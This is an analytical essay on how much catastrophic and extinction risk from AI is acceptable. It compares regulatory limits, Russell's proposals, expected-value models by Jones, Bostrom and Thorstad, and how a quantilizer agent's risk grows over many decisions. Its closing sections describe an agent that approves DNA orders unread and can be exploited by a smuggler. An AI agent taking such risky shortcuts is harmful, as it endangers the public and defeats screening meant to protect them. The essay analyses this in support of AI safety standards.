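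Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill groups of people, but they disagree widely about how strict these should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one in a million is acceptable. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter, with one in a billion unacceptable and one in 100 billion acceptable.

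Such limits usually take the form of a line on a graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly frequency up the side. The slope of the line expresses a moral judgement. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and the expected number of deaths per year stays the same along the line. If the frequency falls with the square of the deaths, the larger accident must be 100 times rarer. The regulator then treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

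Extending such a line to eight billion deaths would give a limit for extinction. The next table does this, starting from the British and Swiss figures for an unacceptable accident with 1,000 deaths. Both slopes are assumed for illustration.

| Unacceptable yearly probability for 1,000 deaths | Extended in proportion to deaths | Extended with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British, 10^−4 | 1.3 × 10^−11 | 1.6 × 10^−18 |
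| Swiss, 10^−9 | 1.3 × 10^−16 | 1.6 × 10^−23 |

Eight billion is eight million times 1,000, so the first British result is 10^−4 divided by eight million. The square rule divides by eight million twice.

The largest and smallest results differ by a factor of almost a trillion, which is a good reason to distrust all four. The strictest would allow one extinction in about 6 × 10^22 years, or more than four trillion times the age of the universe. No evidence could distinguish an agent that meets this limit from one that misses it by a factor of a billion. The people who set the starting figures were also thinking about tankers and tunnels, and a judgement about how much worse 1,000 deaths are than 100 doesn't settle how much worse extinction is than 1,000 deaths. A count of the dead also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, which suggests an even stricter limit to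 people who care about them. Extending the figures to extinction is better evidence that ordinary safety policy implies a very low limit than it is for any particular number.

### Russell's limit for extinction

Russell bases his limit on the risk people accept from nuclear power. He told Whitworth that if people will tolerate a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, the limit for extinction should lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. This is more lenient than the extended lines, because it lowers the limit only by a factor of ten to 100, while extinction would kill vastly more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown. Among eight billion people, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, and one in a billion amounts to eight.

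Accounts differ on the accepted risk of a meltdown. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports it as one in a million per year, ten times higher, but still gives the extinction limit as one in 100 million. The limit evidently isn't derived exactly from the meltdown figure, and it has a separate basis in natural risks. In pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought the human race would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year.

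This limit also began as a comparison, with asteroids instead of a human clerk. But people tolerate the asteroid risk mostly because they have had no choice, so their tolerance doesn't show that they would accept a second risk of the same size. An AI risk that large would make the combined risk twice the asteroid risk alone. On the other hand, if a risk is so small that governments spend little on reducing it, adding an equal one can't be among the worst things a technology could do. The asteroid figure is perhaps best understood as the most risk a developer could reasonably ask for.

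Russell then compares the limit with what AI developers and researchers expect. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher for an AI catastrophe. In the interview with Whitworth, Russell concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. He didn't spell out the calculation, and the limit is per year while the estimates usually aren't. His ratio fits a risk of 0.1% per year, which is roughly a 10% risk spread evenly over a century. If the same 10% were spread over one decade, the yearly risk would be about 1%, and the systems would be one million to ten million times too dangerous.

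The gap is so wide that the exact limit hardly affects the conclusion. Even if a government raised Russell's looser limit 1,000-fold, to one in 100,000 per year, a risk of 0.1% per year would still be 100 times too high.

The estimates are the weaker half of the argument. In the same testimony, Russell was asked whether there is a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. He called it very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He said he didn't know where one economist's figure of 25% came from, other than as a best guess. A critic could reply that if the estimates are guesses, nobody has shown that AI exceeds any limit. Russell's answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In Koch's account, the developer should have to show before release that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. The estimates alone show only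 that many informed people are worried, but under this rule, not knowing the risk would be a reason not to release a system.

Russell does not always accept a small risk. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that rules are effective only if following them necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level, which for human extinction would presumably be zero. Zero is a reasonable aspiration, but as a limit it would forbid almost everything, including the human clerk, who has a tiny chance of letting through a catastrophic order. In an interview with NDTV, *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, he made a more practical request, that governments look at the risks and set an acceptable level for each type of consequence. This is the approach in the FAA's table, extended to more severe consequences.

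### The dispute over particle colliders

Physicists debated what risk of extinction was acceptable before AI made the question urgent. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that its collisions might create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without any sign of such a disaster. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used such astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in 50 million.

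The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this bound was not reassuring enough. With six billion people alive at the time, one chance in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. An experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders would never get permission. Kent compared the bound with existing policy on radiation hazards and concluded that consistency would require a yearly risk of catastrophe no higher than about 10^−15, even if future generations counted for nothing. That is ten million times stricter than Russell's looser limit.

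One in 50 million was an upper bound, and the physicists had theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far lower. Kent objected to treating the bound as sufficient by itself. The case supports an absolute standard in that nobody in the dispute thought it mattered whether the collider was only a few times as dangerous as some other laboratory. It also suggests that AI developers would find such a standard harder to meet. The physicists could point to a natural experiment that had already run an enormous number of times, but developers have no comparable record of superhuman agents doing no harm.

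### Risk thresholds for AI developers

Koessler and colleagues make the general case for applying such limits to the most advanced AI systems. They define a "risk threshold" as a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm, and contrast it with the capability thresholds that developers already use. One example is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

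The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. A capability is only a sign of possible harm, and a company could spend heavily on guarding a capability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also use the same units, such as expected deaths, for different dangers. A company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology may unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk from one as from the other. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk an expensive system poses once it is ready for release.

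A regulator who sets a risk threshold doesn't have to specify the safeguards, which could soon be out of date. Developers can look for the cheapest way to get below the limit. But the regulator must then check each developer's risk estimate, which takes a lot of effort and expertise.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose a government sets the limit for a deliberate release of a pathogen with an AI model's help at one in 100,000 per year. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year to get such help. The developer's safeguards stop 99% of them, and of the attackers who receive adequate instructions, one in 100 could carry out the rest of the plan. If *c* is the chance that the model's instructions are adequate, the expected number of releases per year is

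10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × *c* = 0.001 × *c*.

This stays within the limit as long as *c* is no more than 1%. The capability threshold is therefore a 1% rate of giving adequate instructions, which the developer can test far more easily than the yearly risk of a release. If a model exceeds the threshold, the developer could improve the safeguards to stop 99.9% of attempts, which would raise the threshold to 10%.

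Anyone setting a limit has to decide which harms, period and area it covers before choosing the number. American regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic releases and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the permitted total almost unchanged. Applying the old figure of 30 in a million to the total would have made the rule three times as strict. A limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release would fit a company's planning cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes three years to develop. American nuclear safety goals consider people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that the area may have to be the whole world.

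They also describe serious objections. There have been few incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and rare disasters are hard to estimate in any industry. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit also rewards a developer for producing a low estimate. Regulators could reduce that temptation by having separate outside assessors estimate each step towards a disaster, so that no assessor can steer the result. (Whether anyone could prove compliance is a question for both kinds of standard.)

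Because of these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop a release. Decisions would depend mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. This proposal is weaker than the absolute view, because a developer could exceed the limit and go ahead for other reasons. Koessler and colleagues agree that someone should state how much risk is too much, and they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

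### What current law asks

Governments have begun to require developers to think about acceptable risk, but haven't said how much is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and most companies that have published thresholds chose capabilities.

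The European Union's AI Act goes further in its wording. As Koessler and colleagues explain, it requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, with measures proportionate to their severity and probability. For systems in the Act's high-risk category, such as those used in hiring, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify an acceptable probability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, asks signatories to define their own risk tiers and explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable.

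California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "foreseeable and material" catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. A developer could meet California's requirement while accepting a yearly risk that Russell would consider thousands of times too high, if it described its methods and followed them.

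A statute without a numerical limit may not need one, and a number can be added later. American aviation law uses the phrase "extremely improbable", and the figure of one in a billion appears only in guidance, which has no legal force and which manufacturers may replace with another method if the FAA agrees. A regulator could similarly put a number on "material" or "acceptable" without new legislation. But the FAA could set its number because it had a record of accidents to start from.

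### Whether the number is arbitrary

The most common complaint about an absolute standard is that the number is arbitrary. Aviation's history seems to confirm this. *AMJ25.1309 Change15* describes its assumption of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary, and an assumption of 1,000 would have made the safety limit one in ten billion rather than one in a billion. Regulators elsewhere have mostly copied one another, which Koessler and colleagues find is probably why so many use one in a million per year for the risk to an individual. Others have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and American nuclear regulators looked at the risks of coal power.

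Each of those sources ties its limit to a risk that people already live with, so copying one is less arbitrary than it sounds. It does mean that an absolute limit still depends on a comparison with other risks. But a regulator makes that comparison once, in public, and the resulting number applies to the total risk. Under a relative standard, the comparison continues for as long as the agent operates, and the total can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

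A relative standard also needs an invented number, since nothing in the theory of quantilizers makes 100 the correct risk multiple. A developer who refuses to choose either kind of number only makes it harder for others to find out how much risk the developer has accepted and to object to it.

The choice of limit is also only partly arbitrary. Nobody can show that one in 100 million per year is right for extinction and one in 50 million is wrong, just as nobody can show that a speed limit should be 30 miles per hour rather than 32, but a speed limit of 300 would still be too high. The proposed limits for extinction, from Russell's figure to the strictest of the extended lines, differ enormously, but all of them are at or below one in 100 million per year. If a developer believes that its own technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the century, its estimate is far above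 all of these limits.

The analogy between aviation and AI is weakest here, because experience can correct an arbitrary number in aviation. Aircraft have flown for decades under the assumption of 100 failure conditions, and if it had been badly wrong, regulators would have seen this in the accident record and could have changed the limit. Experience will never correct a limit on extinction risk in this way, because nobody would be left to revise a limit that proved too loose, and people living under one that was too strict would not know how large the lost benefits were.

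## The case for weighing risk against benefit

A small DNA supplier that can't afford a clerk may ship every order unscreened. An AI agent that misses dangerous orders 100 times as often as a careful clerk would still catch some of them, so the supplier's customers and neighbours would be safer with it. At a large company with good clerks, the same agent might save each clerk ten minutes a week but miss many more dangerous orders. A limit on the agent's own risk, whether set as a multiple of human risk or as an absolute number, would either allow the agent in both places or rule it out in both. People who weigh risk against benefit think the two decisions should differ, because the agent's benefits and the screening it would replace are different in each place.

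### The expected-value rule

Suppose that using an agent leads to a catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise brings some benefit. Write *L* for the loss in a catastrophe and *G* for the gain if all goes well, both measured from what would happen without the agent. On average, using the agent changes things by

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

This is positive, and the risk worth taking, when *p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *G*. Solving for *p* gives

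*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the risk tolerance, which now rises with the gain and falls with the loss.

The highest acceptable risk for the same AI system can vary greatly with the value placed on human survival. Suppose a system would save ten million lives if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. If the loss is the eight billion people now alive, the highest acceptable risk is 10 million divided by 8.01 billion, or about one in 800. If the loss also includes 100 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the limit falls to one in ten million. With a quadrillion future people, it falls to one in 100 million, the number Russell proposes as a yearly limit.

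### Starr's search for society's exchange rate

The approach goes back to 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to measure how much risk people accept for a given benefit. He reasoned that society had reached an acceptable balance between the two by trial, error and correction, so accident records should reveal it. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a sport, roughly 1,000 times as great as risks imposed on them. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

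Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. Part of the evidence for the third power came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But most of a miner's wage is for the work itself, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, the extra pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger. Among other activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8 for voluntary risks and about six for imposed ones, though the second figure came from only three data points. The two fitted curves crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. Starr had also put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another reasonable method gave $100.

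Otway and Cohen still thought that people's willingness to accept a risk depends strongly on whether they can control or avoid it. So Starr's broad observation about imposed risks is better supported than his factor of 1,000. His method can't be applied to extinction in any case, because it relies on trial and error, which extinction doesn't allow.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists can also use the value people place on their own lives to calculate how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines a single planner who decides for everyone how long to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. Jones made up the 1% figure to illustrate the trade-off.

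He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's yearly consumption. Another year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption. That is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10%, so the planner should continue using AI. As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and the planner should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the outset and the planner should never start.

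When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by a number γ. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With γ = 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows. The planner then stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%.

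Jones's second model has a single risk, taken when the AI is adopted. The planner adopts the AI if welfare with it, multiplied by the chance of survival, exceeds welfare without it. This is the expected-value rule, where *L* is all the welfare people would have had without AI and *G* is the increase from adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction the planner should accept.

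| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, if death scores 0, an average American life today scores 6 and the maximum is 7, so infinite consumption can add only one point. If the economy otherwise stood still, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to the maximum anyway, and with Jones's discounting of the future this halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1%.

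Longer lives have no such ceiling, because they add years of life, which are what extinction takes away. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones didn't set out to give an exact answer, and the model's estimates of acceptable risk range from 1.9% to 95.1%. The model is more useful for showing why people disagree. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer has reason to be cautious, at least if γ is 2 or more, whereas someone who expects it to double their lifespan can rationally accept far more risk. Even the lowest figure in the table is about two million times Russell's looser yearly limit.

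The planner in this second model must also adopt the AI at once or never. Jones notes that safety work might lower the risk and make it better to wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to allow pauses. A 2025 correction reported that pausing is the better choice in some of the cases, a result that a coding error had hidden.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on whether to wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. He prefers this comparison to the one critics make with Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people already alive, and leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether AI systems have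 moral status.

His first calculation takes one line. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of universal death below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33.3%.

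This is far above most of Jones's figures because Bostrom multiplies remaining life by 35 instead of doubling it, and at first gives the thousandth year the same weight as the next one. When Bostrom instead discounts future years at 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk for launching at once, if the only alternative is never launching, drops to about 44%.

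If delaying the launch lets researchers make the system safer, people should keep waiting while the risk falls faster than people die. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but the 2.5% who die lose their 80% chance of a successful launch, which is also a loss of two points. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay in Bostrom's tables is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, after which a planner following this version of the model would launch with about a 19% chance of killing everybody.

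The best delay changes sharply with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its level each year, the planner should launch immediately. With the 3% discount added, the planner should wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the planner should again launch immediately.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system becomes capable enough, when researchers can test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing the system widely. He adds that nobody controls the timing in practice, and that a pause could go wrong, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers. For these reasons, he doesn't derive a particular policy from the model.

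The arithmetic behind the 97% figure is correct, but it holds only if every launch that doesn't kill everyone leads to a cure for ageing. The figure also comes from comparing a launch with never building superintelligence. The calculation about waiting is more informative, because people who decline to launch this year can still launch later.

### Background risk and the value of the future

The loss in a catastrophe depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (David Thorstad, 2022) shows that people who think the world is very dangerous should, other things being equal, put a lower value on removing any one danger.

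His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk from the present century is worth 0.001 × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. That is half a year at 20% risk and a full century at 0.1%, where it removes all of the present century's risk. The reduction is worth less at 20% because people who escape one danger will probably soon meet another.

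Thorstad uses this against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically important. He doesn't apply it to risk tolerance, but the same arithmetic holds there, because adding a small amount of risk loses as much value as removing the same amount gains. Suppose an AI system would bring a benefit worth a tenth of a century. That benefit would justify an added extinction risk of about 2% in the world with 20% background risk, but only about 0.01% in the world with 0.1%. Higher background risk therefore supports tolerating more risk from AI, which few people who worry about extinction would expect.

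Even if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, reducing risk is worth less when the background risk is higher. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the background risk is 20%, and 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2%.

The exception is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, nearly all the value lies after this century, and the tolerance in the example falls back to about one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that such safety will come, and in a later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, he calls the assumption behind it questionable.

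Bostrom suggests that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. In Thorstad's model, if humanity would face a 20% risk of extinction in every future century without AI and 0.1% with it, launching would be worth up to a 99.6% chance of extinction. But if people could wait a century and then launch safely, the most they should accept now is about 20%, the risk they would avoid by not waiting. The risk a developer should accept therefore depends on the alternative they assume, and it is highest if they assume the choice is "now or never".

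### Consent

A heart patient agrees to the operation, but most of the people a superintelligence might kill would have had no say. Starr's work suggests that people mind imposed risks much more than chosen ones.

People also stand to gain different amounts. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch. Jones's model likewise gives poorer people more reason to accept the risk. At γ = 2, an average American should refuse the AI with a 2% yearly risk in the example above. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only two and a half times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 5% of a year's consumption. The gain is still 10%, so the AI is worth running. But people don't always want what such models imply they should. Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58, so he has less time to wait than younger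 people, yet he finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Defenders of weighing risk against benefit can reply that refusing a technology also has consequences for people who never agreed to the refusal. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would have accepted the risk. If every choice needed unanimous consent, nobody could choose anything, including to leave things as they are.

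This answers the demand that everyone agree to the risk. It doesn't show that imposed deaths should count the same as deaths from natural causes. In ordinary life they don't: a doctor may not secretly test a drug on one patient to save five others. The rule can reflect this by giving imposed deaths extra weight. With Starr's factor of 1,000, which is open to doubt, the limit of one in 800 in the first example becomes one in 800,000. But someone still has to choose the weight, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than a company.

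### Future people

Bostrom's calculation gives no value to people who might be born later. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that others would quote the result to support speeding up AI development, although it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole and offers it as one component of a fuller one. That describes the paper fairly, but it means nobody can use the 97% as their risk tolerance.

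The omission also hides how extinction differs from other mass deaths. In expected years of life, a 97% chance that everyone dies is the same as the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years, but only the first could leave nobody to have children. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats such cases alike, and that people who see a difference might want stricter limits.

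The expected-value rule can include future people, which can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. The 91% figure assumes that lifespans would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine doubled them within 200 years, most of those generations would live longer anyway, and the case for taking a large risk now would mostly disappear.

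### Who does the weighing

Some AI companies already weigh benefits against risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's 2025 safety framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's 2025 framework weighs the two when setting its standards for releasing a model. They call these references to benefits limited, and warn that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and handles unquantifiable harms poorly.

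A developer also keeps part of the gain from a release while bearing little of the loss. Suppose a release would bring the world $8 trillion in benefits, of which the developer, currently worth $400 billion, would keep $400 billion. Counting only its own money, the developer should accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones cites about $10 million as a typical American value for one life. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the world should accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000.

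Honesty among developers would not fully solve this. If ten companies estimate the same benefit and each makes some error, the one with the highest estimate releases first, even if the other nine have correctly decided to hold back. A company can also count beating a less careful rival as a benefit, and its rivals can do the same.

A natural reply is that someone other than the developer should do the weighing. Medicines regulators decide whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects, and they make the manufacturer supply the evidence. In aviation, the FAA sets the limit rather than the manufacturers. An AI regulator could likewise publicly estimate the benefits of a release, count the losses to people who will never be customers, and assess what would be lost by waiting a year. Like every other version of this rule, this one would still require an estimate of *p*.

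## How the number of actions changes the total risk

Even a reliable estimate of *p* doesn't settle how dangerous an agent is, because *p* is the risk of one action and an agent may take millions. Suppose that a clerk at the DNA company has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision and makes 10,000 decisions a year. The clerk's yearly risk is then 1 in 100,000. The company now installs a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that makes 10 million decisions a year. The developer promised at most 100 times human risk per decision, and the agent stays within that multiple every time. Its risk per decision can still be as high as one in ten million, which over the year adds up to one expected catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

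1 − (1 − 10^−7)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The agent's expected number of catastrophes per year is 100,000 times the clerk's, because its risk per decision is 100 times as high and it makes 1,000 times as many decisions. Working around the clock, the agent makes about 19 decisions a minute. It therefore accumulates as much risk in just over five minutes as the clerk does in a year, and as much in three and a half hours as the clerk does in a 40-year career.

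The 63% is an upper limit, reached only if every action by which a clerk might cause a catastrophe ranks in the top hundredth for orders cleared. If dangerous actions were no more common there than elsewhere, the quantilizer would be as risky per decision as the clerk, and its yearly risk would be about 1%. If the top hundredth contained no dangerous actions, its risk would be zero. A buyer who knows only the multiple can't tell which of these cases applies. Where dangerous shortcuts save time, as they do on the Friday with the backlog, it makes sense to plan for the full 63%.

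### Replaced and added decisions

Ten million decisions is also the yearly work of 1,000 clerks, who together already posed a risk of about 1% a year. If the agent replaces all of them and does nothing else, the total number of decisions stays the same, and a defender of the relative standard can fairly object to comparing the agent with a single clerk.

This objection removes the factor of 1,000 but leaves the factor of 100. Replacing the clerks with the agent could still raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 63%. The total risk stays the same only if the multiple is one.

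The objection also fails if the agent takes on new work. Write *N*₁ for the number of decisions that the agent takes over from people and *N*₂ for the number that nobody made before. The expected number of catastrophes per year changes by

*N*₁ × (*p* − *h*) + *N*₂ × *p*.

Suppose the company had only 100 clerks, so that one million of the agent's decisions are replacements and nine million are new. With a multiple of 100, the replacements add 0.099 expected catastrophes a year and the new decisions add 0.9. With a multiple of one, the replacements add nothing, but the new decisions still raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to about 1%.

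Companies are likely to take on new work when decisions cost less. A company that pays a clerk by the hour checks each order once. With an agent, it could recheck all its past orders whenever the list of known pathogens changes and accept thousands of small customers it used to turn away. Some of this work would prevent catastrophes, and the formula doesn't include that benefit.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, notes that agents' actions are often faster than the human actions they replace, such as when agents edit encyclopedias and other web pages at scale. Agents that create their own tools can also extend what they do without human effort. So even if a developer sells an agent purely as a replacement for human work, customers or the agent itself may later give it more to do.

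### Risk per decision, task, year or benefit

An agent and a clerk may make different numbers of decisions to do the same work. Suppose a clerk makes ten decisions to screen one order, while the agent makes 50 because it looks up every detail separately. The agent then screens 200,000 orders a year, the work of 200 clerks instead of 1,000. Suppose also that the clerk catches one forged licence per 1,000 orders and the agent catches two. The agent's figures in the table are the highest that its promise allows.

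| Unit | Clerk's expected catastrophes | Agent's expected catastrophes | Agent's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| One order screened | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 500 |
| One forged licence caught | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| One year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

Risk per decision is a fair measure when the agent and the person make the same kinds of decisions, and the same number of them, for the same work. Otherwise a developer can manipulate it. Splitting each decision into ten smaller ones, each at the permitted limit, would leave the multiple at 100 but raise the risk per order tenfold. Combining decisions also distorts the comparison, because a single command to approve 250 orders can do as much harm as 250 separate approvals.

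*Insuring Every Action* (2026), which proposes controlling agents with methods from insurance, treats the action as the unit of risk because the software running an agent often can't undo an action's side effects. Applying controls to individual actions makes sense, since a control can stop an action before it takes effect, but the action isn't necessarily the right unit for comparing an agent with a person.

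For a company choosing between an agent and a clerk, risk per task is usually the fairer measure. The orders need screening either way, and the number of steps each screening takes doesn't matter to the company. The comparison is fair only if cheap screening doesn't increase the number of orders.

People who live with the danger have more reason to care about the risk per year than the risk per order. Someone who would die in a pandemic is no better off because the company screened many orders before the pandemic began. But comparing workers by their yearly risk is unfair, because a clerk who does half as much work looks twice as safe. A yearly multiple should therefore compare the agent with everyone it replaces. The agent's yearly risk is 100,000 times that of one clerk but 500 times that of the 200 clerks it replaces, which is the same as its multiple per order.

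Measuring risk per unit of benefit takes better work into account, which is why the multiple per forged licence is 250 rather than 500. It is a fair way to compare two means to the same end, as when travellers compare a train and a car by deaths per mile. But the benefit must be something people want. Dividing the risk by the agent's score on its stated goal would make a quantilizer look better than it should, because a quantilizer selects actions for that score. Even if the risk per unit of benefit stays constant, the total risk grows as the benefits grow.

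### Harm from a combination of decisions

All these totals assume that the harms of separate decisions add up. But some harms depend on a combination of decisions, and a quantilizer that makes each choice separately can then far exceed its multiple. Partly for this reason, MIRI warns in its summary that quantilizers behave poorly when decisions repeat.

Taylor illustrates the problem with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution picks every number with equal probability. An agent with *q* = 1/8 that plays the games separately picks from the best eighth in each, so both its numbers are at least 0.875. If harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, the base distribution causes it 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time, while the agent causes it every time. The agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution,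 although neither choice on its own exceeded the limit of 8 times.

An agent that treats the two games as one decision ranks pairs of numbers by their total. The best eighth of all pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5. Plotted as points in a unit square, these pairs fill a triangle in one corner with an area of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 1/8. The harmful pairs fill 1/64 of the square, all of it inside the triangle, so the agent picks one of them 1/64 ÷ 1/8 = 1/8 of the time. That is 8 times the base rate, as guaranteed. But the agent's total averages only 1.67, compared with 1.875 when it chooses separately.

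If the cost of a pair is the sum of its two numbers' costs, choosing the numbers separately is also safe. The expected cost of each game is then at most 8 times what it is under the base distribution, so the same bound holds for the total.

Over *n* separate choices, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/*q*)^*n* times as likely as under the base distribution. At *q* = 0.01, this factor is 10,000 for two decisions and ten billion for five. An agent can reach this limit, as the Friday backlog shows. The clerk approves everything unread on one Friday in 100, so if the Fridays are independent, the chance of doing so on five particular Fridays in a row is one in ten billion. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so every time. A smuggler could exploit this by sending harmless forged orders on four Fridays to test whether anyone checks, then sending a dangerous one on the fifth only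 if the first four got through. The clerk would almost certainly stop the smuggler, but the agent would approve all five orders unread.

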